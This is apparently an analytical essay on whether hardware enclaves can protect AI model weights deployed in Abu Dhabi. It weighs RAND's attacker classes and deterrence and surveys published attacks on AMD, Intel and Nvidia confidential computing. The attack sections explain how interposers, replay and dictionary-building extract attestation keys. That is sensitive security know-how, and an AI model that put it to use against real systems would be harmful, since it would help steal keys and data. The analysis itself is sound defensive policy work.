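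The protection depends on an honest manufacturer and on nobody tampering with the chip on its way to the data center. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware Nvidia has signed. This stops a host from loading its own firmware, but it doesn't protect against a mistake or a back door in firmware that Nvidia did sign. To plant a back door there, a Gulf state would have to compromise an American company's development process, which is much harder than bribing a technician in Abu Dhabi.

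The GPU's protection depends on a CPU enclave, and the white paper names Intel's and AMD's, so the developer also has to trust a second manufacturer. Nvidia now says its confidential computing covers its own CPUs too. For the GB300 systems in Abu Dhabi, that coverage would have to include their Grace CPUs, and the developer would then depend on Nvidia alone for both processors.

Finally, the attestation key has to stay secret. A host that had it could sign a false report that passes every check and receive the key that decrypts the weights. The measured image, the fresh random number and the approved list would then offer no protection.

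### Software flaws and their repair

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two CPU enclaves that Nvidia's white paper names, using only the powers of a malicious host.

Three of the attacks exploit the same feature of AMD's design. A modern AMD processor consists of several smaller chips, connected to each other and to memory by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Firmware sets up the network's routes each time the machine starts. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. But AMD's security processor, which sets up the enclave's protections, relied on those routes to deliver its data, according to XCA, the researchers' website on these attacks.

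*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed how a host could use that power to let its hypervisor read and alter the memory of any protected virtual machine. When the machine starts, the security processor writes a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attacker's firmware skips two calls that should lock the routes, then changes the routes so that the security processor's writes disappear. The table stays empty, but the processor reports that protection is on. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time, without physical access and without running any code in the victim's machine (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

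The ETH Zurich researchers also forged attestation reports and switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Either attack would defeat the six steps above, because the key service would approve the server and send the key, and the host would then read the weights from memory.

AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and the researchers published it in April 2026. AMD's firmware updates cover three generations of its server processors. A related attack, BreakFAST, redirects the security processor's writes to gain control of the network that configures the chip's components. According to XCA, the researchers told AMD about BreakFAST on September 26, 2025, and agreed to keep it confidential until May 12, 2026.

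XCA's *Mior*, published in September 2026, describes another attack, which redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The device returns the answers that the processor's checks expect, but the memory protections remain uninitialized. The host can again read and change protected memory and forge valid reports.

Other attacks exploit different weaknesses in AMD's processors:

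- StackWarp uses an undocumented control setting to shift the stack pointer, which keeps track of a program's place in its working memory, inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack can recover a private encryption key from one faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw as medium in severity and described the attacker as someone with administrator privileges, which a malicious host has from the start.
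- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. It builds on an earlier family of attacks that AMD had already addressed, and it succeeds partly because of gaps in those repairs.
- Heracles and Relocate-Vote, from researchers in Toronto and Zurich, let a malicious hypervisor extract sensitive data. AMD had released mitigations by October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

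StackWarp is the strongest example of the repair process working. AMD issued updates in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026, although updates for some embedded processors were not due until at least April. An operator who installed the updates on time was protected from anyone who learned of the flaw through its publication.

The protocols around the enclave have had problems too. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client checks an honest enclave but sends its data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw has a high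 severity rating and affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A host state that controls the data center's network is well placed to divert such a connection, which could cause a key service to send the weights' key to the wrong machine. The standards body is adding formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a protocol behaves as intended.

Most of this evidence concerns AMD. The Abu Dhabi systems use Nvidia's Grace, which may not have the same vulnerabilities. Gu and colleagues also cite published attacks on Intel's enclaves. The AMD record shows that a widely sold enclave can fail against the attacker it was built to resist, and more than once through the same part of the chip.

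Attestation helps a developer enforce firmware updates because the report includes the firmware version, and the developer can refuse keys to a server that has not installed an update. AMD makes the reported version hard to fake by deriving a different attestation key for each version. That safeguard fails if an attacker obtains the secret from which the chip derives those keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software.

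All these repairs began when academics reported flaws to the manufacturer. A state that found a flaw would have no reason to report it, and could use it until someone else found it too. A later update would protect the next model, but not the one the state had already copied.

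## The case that enclaves raise the host's cost and risk

A host state that finds an unpublished flaw in an enclave can read the weights. A developer who still wants enclaves in Abu Dhabi can therefore argue only that an enclave is one obstacle among several, and that a state must spend more or risk exposure to get past them all. RAND's 2024 report on model weights makes this case most fully. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others. An enclave can stop an administrator from copying a server's memory, but the developer can still lose the weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

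### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of operational capacity (OC). Each class has a matching security level (SL).

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | RAND's wording for a system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
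| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" |
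| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

The classes describe operations, not countries. RAND counts many of the world's intelligence agencies in OC4 but does not assign any Gulf state to a class. A Gulf intelligence service plausibly belongs in OC4 too, and a government that wanted one model badly enough could give the operation more people and money than OC4 allows. The budgets cover only the operation, not the resources the state already has.

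RAND's wording weakens as the attackers get stronger. At SL4 the system "can likely" defeat "most" standard operations. If that means 95 percent of them, a state that made ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting through at least once. RAND makes the same general point about repeated attempts and estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 operations of this class a year, against all their targets together. At SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that the system withstands attack. RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought a company would probably need help from the national security agencies.

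### What RAND asked of the enclave

Confidential computing enters RAND's list at SL4. At the same level RAND asks for:

- guards and digital systems on every route to the machines, so that no one person or pair can reach them without further approval;
- hardware that limits how fast data can leave;
- simple, special-purpose chips for every outside connection, which cannot run arbitrary programs;
- a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have direct experience of attacks by capable states;
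- four independent security layers.

The output limit shows how these measures are supposed to support each other. RAND suggests limiting output to about 5 percent of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, so a thief who had broken into the server would need 20 years to send out the whole file. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and advises planners to assume that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the file's size. Sending out a tenth of the file would take two years, which still leaves the developer time to notice.

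The bandwidth limit is less effective against the host. RAND's example of hardware that enforces such a limit is a low-bandwidth cable, which someone in the building can replace. While the enclave is secure, replacing the cable gains the host nothing, because only ciphertext and the model's answers leave the enclave. If the enclave fails, the host can read the memory in place and doesn't need the cable.

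RAND set three conditions for the enclave. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside. It must run only audited, signed code that releases nothing but the model's replies. And it must include protection against physical attacks, which RAND said "current implementations of confidential computing in GPUs do not", citing a 2023 Nvidia document on the H100. That claim is slightly overstated, because Nvidia's threat model covers some physical attacks, but it holds for an attacker who can open the chip's package.

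RAND had therefore qualified the case for enclaves a year before researchers attacked the memory bus in 2025. Anyone who cites RAND to support an enclave requirement for Abu Dhabi has to show that the chips there meet RAND's third condition. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs now encrypt their memory, which meets part of that condition.

Other work suggests that closing the remaining gaps is hard. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), a report on enforcing export rules inside AI chips, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of complex technical work to do it, with tamper protection the main difficulty. If they had started immediately, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open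 challenge.

In 2024, RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" among experts on only two points, one of which was that confidential computing is a strategic next step for protecting weights. The experts expected a correct implementation to bring a major improvement in the near term, but they called the technology "nascent and not production-ready".

They disagreed on most other questions about strong attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which ones contribute most to security. Their support is good evidence that a developer should use enclaves, but not of how much protection an enclave adds.

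### Whether the layers are independent

RAND calls a security layer independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely. It calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects stronger attackers to have found more flaws that nobody else knows about. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that no single technique protects enough against tampering during chip design and manufacture, so defenders have to combine several.

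Layers of protection add more security when they are independent. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of defeating each of four independent layers, the chance of defeating all four is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If one person can open all four, the attacker needs only that person, and the chance is still 20 percent.

In a foreign data center, the security layers that the building's owner controls are the most likely to share a weakness. Already at SL3, RAND calls for the AI company or a high-end professional security service, rather than the building owner, to handle physical security. At SL4 it calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected area around them. If G42 supplies the guards, the door locks and the cameras in Abu Dhabi, a developer should count them as one layer. The enclave is valuable in such a building because its security depends on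 a manufacturer and a key service elsewhere.

Obstacles on any one route add up, but a thief with several routes has to overcome only those on the easiest. RAND's experts estimated each kind of attack's chance of success against an average technology company with ordinary security. They gave an OC4 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding by bribery, and a 20 to 40 percent chance of obtaining a secret that undermines a whole protocol, such as the key Intel uses to sign its firmware. An attestation key is the same kind of secret, although RAND does not name it. On these figures, an intelligence service would try bribery before trying to obtain such a key.

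The enclave makes bribery harder even if a laboratory could eventually break the hardware. Bribing an administrator in Abu Dhabi is no longer enough, and the host has to recruit someone who approves the enclave's software or runs the key service. There are fewer such people, and the developer can keep them all in another country.

For SL5, RAND proposes a different kind of machine that would hold the weights permanently inside a tamperproof enclosure, allow only inference and fine-tuning (further training on new data), and have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Its specification was also incomplete, because it called for the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that has only four levels. RAND also recommended asking national security agencies for guidance.

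### A host that hides and a host that does not

Detection deters only attackers who would lose something if caught. CNAS distinguishes "minimally, covertly, and openly adversarial" settings for exported chips and argues that the necessary defenses depend on the setting. CNAS is writing about enforcing export rules, but the distinction between covert and open attackers also applies to a host that wants the model weights.

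Suppose the model is worth V to the host, and extracting the weights has a direct cost of C. The developer or the US government finds out with probability p, and the host then loses L, such as future chips, cloud contracts and American investment. A host that weighs only these things will steal the weights if V is greater than C + pL.

C alone is unlikely to deter a state. An OC4 operation's entire budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The Gulf states have much more at stake in L, so the case for enclaves depends largely on p. An enclave without a software flaw raises p because it forces the host to open a rack, remove a server or fit a device, all of which can leave evidence.

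CNAS therefore recommends "tamper-evident" chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, as more feasible than tamperproof ones. It thinks they could be enough where someone can occasionally inspect the hardware. RAND's inspections would also look for signs of tampering. At SL3, staff would sweep the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month, and at SL5 they would check the machines about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

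A tamper-evident seal protects model weights less well than it protects chips, because nobody can recall a stolen model. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a smuggled chip can have the chip's licence withdrawn, but by the time an inspector finds one on a server in Abu Dhabi, the weights may already have been stolen.

A seal also deters the host only if the inspections happen. The host decides who enters the country, though refusing an inspector would itself be a warning. A covert host would prefer a better excuse, such as claiming that a server had failed and been repaired. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain in their victims' systems for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer should not assume that p is high. RAND also says attackers often consider physical operations riskier than remote ones because physical intruders are easier to catch and the law punishes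 them more heavily. Legal punishment is not a deterrent when the intruder works for the government that runs the police.

If a host seizes the site openly, the probability of detection, p, is already 1, and better seals cannot raise it. Washington's threat of a large penalty, L, may still deter this host, but the threat would be the same without an enclave. RAND describes a military takeover as not too difficult for a state, but enormously costly and likely to provoke significant retaliation.

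The enclave still limits what a seizure can achieve, because the temporary keys that protect its memory are lost when the processor loses power. A host that unplugs the servers to move them to a laboratory loses the decrypted weights. The developer learns of the seizure at once and stops sending keys, so the host must attack the machines on site while they are running.

A patient host would start by secretly extracting an attestation key from one machine and using it to forge a report and obtain the weights. It would seize the building later or not at all. While it works in secret, the risk of detection can still deter it, as with any covert attacker.

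To deal with owners who refuse to cooperate, CNAS proposes an operating licence, similar to offline licensing, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew. The licence would make seized chips less valuable if the security module that enforces it resists tampering, but it would not protect a model the host had already copied.

### Making one machine worth less

Apple has also tried to make attacks harder by reducing what a single compromised server reveals. Its Private Cloud Compute system runs customers' AI requests on Apple's own servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out a rule called non-targetability, under which an attacker must not be able to target particular users' data without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system. Apple says this must hold "even for exceptionally sophisticated attackers" who can tamper with the machines in the supply chain.

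Apple designed the routing of requests so that an attacker who controls a few servers cannot steer a chosen person's requests to them. If a system has 1,000 servers and assigns requests at random, one compromised server receives about one request in a thousand. To read most of what one person sends, the attacker has to compromise most of the servers, which costs more and gives Apple more chances to notice. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this property, called non-targetability, as new to machine learning and says it also reduces the harm from hardware leaks.

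According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can also inspect the software that runs in its data centers, and a published guide explains how the protections hold up in various attack scenarios. Inspection makes a secret change to the software easier to discover, but it would not reveal a probe on a circuit board. Apple relies partly on landlords for physical security. Apple (2026) names Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as providers of guards and similar safeguards for the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute.

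Apple's argument works for users' data, since each server handles only a little of it, but not for model weights, which every server running the model needs. A large model may be spread over many chips, but those chips sit together, and a host that breaks into one such group gets all the weights. Adding servers therefore makes Apple's users safer, but in Abu Dhabi it gives the host more machines to choose from.

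The same deployment could therefore protect a hospital's prompts well but the model that answers them poorly. A developer who cites Apple's design as a precedent for protecting weights would be relying on similar hardware without the feature that makes a physical attack expensive.

### How much more the host must pay

The claim that enclaves raise the host's costs is hard to disprove. If no theft comes to light, the enclave appears to have worked, and if the host steals the model, an advocate can say the theft would have cost less without the enclave. Critics are right that the claim is empty unless it specifies the attacker and how much that attacker's costs rise.

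RAND's classes let an advocate make a claim specific enough to refute. An advocate could claim, for example, that nobody can obtain the weights from a server in Abu Dhabi with less than an OC3 operation, meaning ten professionals, several months and $1 million. One person who did it in a few weeks for $10,000 would refute the claim. A claim about detection needs similar detail, such as how long a server must be missing before the developer investigates, who investigates, and how often the investigators would recognize tampering.

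A claim that enclaves raise the host's cost also has to state what they are being compared with. Even a mediocre enclave raises the cost compared with an ordinary server, because administrators can no longer copy memory from their desks. Enclaves mostly meet this low standard when their software is up to date, but a developer who has shown this has not shown that the cost is high enough to deter a state.

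RAND does not estimate how many more people or dollars an attacker would need because of the enclave alone. Its security levels describe whole organizations with every listed measure in place, and it offers them as a rough guide, not a standard. RAND does say that reviewers should attack each independent layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. Under that rule, a developer could not use the guards outside to excuse a broken enclave.

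## The case that enclaves promise little against a state on its own soil

Intel and AMD design their enclaves assuming that the guards outside do their job, whereas RAND would judge an enclave assuming that those guards have already failed. A sceptic about enclaves in Abu Dhabi can base most of the case on this difference, using Intel's and AMD's own documents.

### What the makers leave out

In its January 2020 white paper, *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD says SEV-SNP protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads what remains in them. Tampering with the wires between processor and memory while the virtual machine is running, which AMD calls "on-line DRAM integrity attacks", is out of scope. AMD's reason is that such attacks are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. The paper opens with a notice that every description of the technology is a goal, not guaranteed performance.

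Intel claims somewhat more for TDX. Its white paper describes added defense against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including attempts to capture, change or move the contents through the memory's connections. The claimed defense does not cover replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the data. Nagaraju Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists "simple physical attack protection" among TDX's key objectives and gives memory probing as an example.

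In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory module to read or alter the traffic. Intel said the first two were outside the scope of its memory encryption, which gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. TEE.fail then extended the method to newer processors. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025), published on October 28, that the new work "does not change Intel’s previous out of scope statement".

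AMD took the same position. On September 30, its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledged that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard might read and alter protected data, but the company planned no mitigations. AMD also planned none for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope", according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

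Both companies present these exclusions as long settled, but their older documents are less clear. AMD cites the threat table in its 2020 paper, but the only physical attack on a running machine in that table is corrupting memory, and TEE.fail reads memory traffic without changing it. Intel cites a 2021 publication about SGX, its older enclave, but its TDX paper lists capturing memory contents among the attacks TDX helps resist. A buyer who read these documents closely in 2024 could reasonably have expected some protection against a device that only reads memory traffic.

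Nvidia made the plainest promise about such devices. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states the goal that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". (PCIe connects the CPU to the GPU, and DDR is the server's main memory.) The August 2025 edition (Nertney and Mandakolathur) keeps this goal. Both editions place "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope.

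Nvidia can protect data on the PCIe link with its own encryption, but it depends on the CPU to protect data in main memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this data is "encrypted and secured with facilities provided by the CPU vendors". They name Intel and AMD, both of which now disclaim protection against the attack. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers told buyers that their attack also breaks GPU attestation, because Nvidia's system uses the protected virtual machine on the CPU as its anchor.

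The sceptic's evidence has a gap here, because the Abu Dhabi systems use Nvidia's Grace, an Arm processor, and Intel's and AMD's statements do not establish what Nvidia would cover. The 2023 edition also accepted CPUs with Arm's enclave design, but the 2025 edition lists only Intel's and AMD's. Nvidia's own exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks is the closest guide.

### The building the makers take for granted

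When AMD learned of StackWarp, it issued an update, and a developer could then refuse keys to any server without it. But AMD planned no mitigations for the interposer attacks on its enclave, so the developer has no new version to check for. A server with an interposer runs the same firmware as one without, and its attestation report can look the same. The developer therefore has to find out who can open the rack, which chipmakers leave to the customer.

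*AMD SEV-SNP*, a 2026 introduction to AMD's enclave of the same name, explains that in most clouds the company that houses the hardware also runs the hypervisor. Customers distrust that company as the hypervisor's operator but have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware.

The makers' protection holds only if the host does not physically tamper with the machines. This condition makes some sense for an ordinary cloud, where a rogue administrator at a keyboard is a common danger, and a company that sent engineers to tap its customers' servers would risk its business and answer to a court. In Abu Dhabi, the state's national security adviser chairs the company that owns the building, and the courts belong to the same state. The developer wants an enclave because it does not trust the host, but it must still trust the host not to tamper with the machines.

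The introduction argues that the 2025 attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. That is fair to AMD, which did not promise to stop tampering with a running machine. But for a developer choosing a country to host its weights, the attacks are a reason to doubt the site.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, a June 2025 workshop paper, called for threat models to include physical access before these attacks appeared. It argues that enclaves for whole virtual machines implicitly depend on trusting the cloud provider, yet attestation does not tie the report to that provider. A customer can therefore confirm that a processor is genuine without learning whose data center it is in.

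In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) granted that the attacks need physical access but rejected this as a defense for the makers: "But that’s exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He describes enclaves as meant to separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If the company running the chip can undo the protection by opening the case, the customer has to trust that company again.

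A reader named Rob Stubbs disagreed in a comment under the post. He thought the main benefits were protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He thought resisting every physical threat would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys.

AMD's own slides support both readings. In a 2021 presentation for the company, Singh recommended SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". On the next slide, he summarized the threat model and listed only "offline" physical attacks among the physical attacks it prevents. The first slide alone would support approving the Abu Dhabi site, but the limit on the second is a reason to ask who guards it.

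### A state acting at home

RAND warns that model weights are significantly harder to secure for organizations based where intelligence services have a history of "cyber or physical operations on their own soil", but it names no countries and does not say how much harder. The warning applies to more than enclaves, and RAND lists it among the reasons its own estimates may understate the threat.

Each of RAND's estimates combines whether a weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. The last of these would probably differ most for a host state. RAND's list of physical methods runs from slipping past access controls to an armed break-in and a military takeover. An armed break-in by a foreign service is close to an act of war, but the host's police could carry out the same entry as a search. RAND also lists extortion,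 and a government that issues residence permits can threaten to revoke a foreign technician's. A server hall that met SL4 in Virginia would therefore protect less in Abu Dhabi, even with identical equipment.

The warning needs adjusting before it applies to the Gulf. It is about organizations based in such a country, but OpenAI and Microsoft are based in the United States and can keep the key service and the people who approve the enclave's software there. Only the building and the local staff are within the host's reach. RAND's condition also concerns a government's conduct at home. The reports of covert Emirati hacking that CSIS describes show willingness and skill, but they do not by themselves prove such conduct at home.

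The warning against enclaves also applies to the guards, locks and staff vetting, which depend on people who live under the host's law. It is a good reason to doubt the site as a whole, but a weaker reason to leave out the enclave, because a program abroad can withhold the enclave's key.

### When the requirement changes what is sent

An enclave requirement could even raise the expected loss if it persuades officials or companies to send more valuable weights abroad. No source in this debate makes this argument in full, but it follows from the gap between what buyers are told about enclaves and what the makers cover.

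The expected loss is q × V, where q is the chance that the host obtains a model and V is the harm if it does. In an invented example, officials would allow only an older model on ordinary servers, with q at 30 percent and V at 1, so the expected loss is 0.3. If they require enclaves, q falls to 15 percent, but they feel able to allow the newest model, with V at 3, and the expected loss rises to 0.45. Requiring enclaves reduces the expected loss only if it cuts the chance of theft by a larger factor than it raises the harm from a theft.

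Officials can roughly judge V from a model's abilities, but they have very little evidence for estimating q. The makers' exclusions suggest that q may fall by less against this host than the sales material implies. Attestation could make people overestimate the protection further. A developer who receives valid reports from Abu Dhabi every day may come to treat them as evidence that nobody has touched the machines, which the reports don't measure.

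The public record gives this argument little support so far. No published document shows an official approving a shipment because the servers had enclaves, and the papers on the Gulf deals hardly mention the technology. Washington loosened its rules for the UAE in July 2026 without any known enclave condition. If the weights will go to Abu Dhabi anyway, leaving out the enclave doesn't change V and only raises q.

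The argument therefore applies only where the enclave changes the decision. That seems more likely when a company's security team decides whether its newest model may run abroad than in a trade negotiation. The team can avoid this problem by first choosing which models may leave, assuming the host can open the servers, and then requiring enclaves anyway.

### Which replies hold if the host can enter at will

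Defenders of enclaves reply that excluding an attack from the threat model doesn't mean the maker thinks it is easy. The maker may exclude it because most customers would not pay for the defense. Makers also sometimes add protection against attacks they exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access to exploit and lies outside the threat model, but AMD still released updates for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. Intel pointed owners of its newer server processors to an integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

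This reply is correct about what the documents prove, but it is weaker when the host can physically enter the data center. AMD argued in 2020 that an attacker needs local access and resources. A host state already has the access, so the remaining barrier is resources, and a news report that Schneier quotes calls TEE.fail "low-cost" and "low-complexity". The threat model can't show whether the attacks it excludes are hard or easy, so that has to be measured.

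The best reply for Stargate UAE is that an American operator may control the server hall. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an attacker has to install an interposer on the machine itself, so these attacks are harder in tightly guarded places such as a cloud provider's data center. Intel says customers should understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and that an owner can show during attestation which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds. With a list of Oracle's certificates, OpenAI's key service could refuse any server that was not Oracle's, so the host could not pass off a machine from its own laboratory as part of the cluster.

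The list identifies the machine but doesn't show who has opened it since. A host state that can enter the data center at will can open one of Oracle's servers, and the server's certificate will still be valid. An American operator does not keep out a government whose permission it needs to be there, but it still raises the risk of detection, because its staff may notice the visit and report it to headquarters.

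The last reply is that most theft begins in software, where enclaves are strongest. Seven of RAND's 38 attack methods are forms of unauthorized physical access, but that count doesn't measure how often thieves use each method. Public cases are also a poor guide to what a state would do, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

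Even so, the reply holds fully against everyone who cannot get into the data hall: hackers working for a third country, criminals, other tenants, and an administrator with no accomplice on site. Abu Dhabi would attract all of these, which is reason enough to require enclaves there. Enclaves also stop the host from attacking over the network, as long as their software is sound. The host then has to send someone to open a server, which it has the authority to do.

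## What the memory-bus attacks of 2025 broke

A technician sent by the host state to open a server can reach the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. A processor keeps very little data on its chip, so an enclave's contents constantly cross these wires as ciphertext. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that read or redirect this traffic with a cheap interposer placed on the bus. WireTap and TEE.fail come from overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, so two groups found the same weakness independently.

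### Encryption that repeats itself

The attacks exploit the way Intel and AMD apply the cipher, and none breaks the cipher itself. *TEE Anchor* explains that today's server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose an enclave stores a yes-or-no answer at address 12, where yes always encrypts to 83 and no to 41. Someone watching the memory bus sees 83, 41, 41, 83 and cannot decrypt any of it. But if the watcher once asks the enclave a question whose answer must be yes and sees 83, they know that 83 means yes whenever it appears at address 12. The watcher can build a dictionary this way without the encryption key. Each address needs its own entries, because yes might encrypt to 57 at address 13. The watcher also has to start again after each reboot on machines with the feature Intel (2026)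 describes, in which a value that changes at every reboot feeds into the memory key.

Processors encrypt memory in blocks of 128 bits, and a block can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. A dictionary of ciphertexts helps only where the enclave uses few of those values, and WireTap used one against what Intel calls "low entropy data". A random signing key doesn't look like such data, but the program that signs with it handles secret numbers in small pieces. Suppose the program takes a secret number two bits at a time and, for each pair, fetches one of four prepared values from a table. The watcher records the four ciphertexts as the program fills the table, then matches each fetch to one of them. Each fetch reveals two bits, so 128 fetches reveal a 256-bit number that nobody could guess. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering an Intel attestation key on this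 principle from a single signing operation.

Old ciphertext also stays valid. Suppose the enclave writes "access open" to address 20 at eleven o'clock and "access closed" at noon. An attacker who saved the earlier ciphertext can put it back at one o'clock. The processor decrypts it normally, because it was validly encrypted for that address under the current key. The processor would need a freshness check to detect the swap, such as a counter that rises with every write and that the attacker cannot reach.

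The encryption in Intel's enclaves for personal computers did vary with every write, and the enclaves resisted replay. Chuang and colleagues call the server design a step back, which Intel took to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because it reduced performance.

This tradeoff matters for AI because a 512-megabyte enclave would hold only about a two-thousandth of a one-terabyte model. Intel's redesign made its enclaves big enough to serve large models, but it also made their ciphertext repeat.

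### Three attacks on the wires

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already attacked an enclave through the memory bus in 2020. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, they recorded the memory addresses that a processor sent unencrypted and used them to work out the enclave's pattern of memory use. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for the equipment used in that attack and call such figures vastly overestimated.

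WireTap is a passive attack, in which a device copies memory-bus traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The attack extracted an attestation key from SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave. According to Intel (2025), it was specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Current servers use the faster DDR5, and for a few weeks defenders could still hope that its traffic would be too hard to copy.

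Battering RAM is an active attack that uses a device, which cost KU Leuven less than 50 euros, to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory (aliasing). The processor controls access to memory by checking the address, so the check still passes when the device redirects a permitted request to a forbidden location. Because the processor does not check whether data is current, it also accepts old ciphertext that the attacker has put back. Intel confirms that the researchers could read and write anywhere in the memory that SGX protects, and AMD acknowledged a similar exposure in SEV-SNP.

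The Leuven team had already used aliasing in a 2024 attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory when a server starts. Battering RAM's device can start redirecting addresses after those checks finish, so the firmware did not stop the attack.

TEE.fail extended passive listening to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. The researchers tested a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 system. Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The equipment again cost under $1,000.

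The interposer captures traffic on only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 channels to enable SGX or TDX. Chuang and colleagues therefore changed the operating system's kernel, which assigns memory to programs, to put the secrets they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also controlled when the enclave ran so that they could match the traffic to what the enclave was doing. Without this control, a cleaner who plugged in an interposer would collect a small part of the traffic and have little idea what it meant. A host state that runs the server's software already has this control. At Stargate UAE, where American companies are to run the software, the host would have to break into the operating system as well as the rack.

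| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel third-generation Xeon | Intel third-generation Xeon, AMD with SEV-SNP | Intel fifth-generation Xeon, AMD Zen 5 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Passive, builds a dictionary | Active, redirects addresses | Passive, builds a dictionary |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | The server's memory modules, and control over the enclave's running | The motherboard, and privileged control of the host's software | A memory slot, and a modified operating system kernel |
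| Result | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel attestation key that works for SGX and TDX, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Main limits | Older servers, SGX only | Older servers, and Intel's integrity mode hinders it | No AMD or Nvidia attestation key, no GPU memory |

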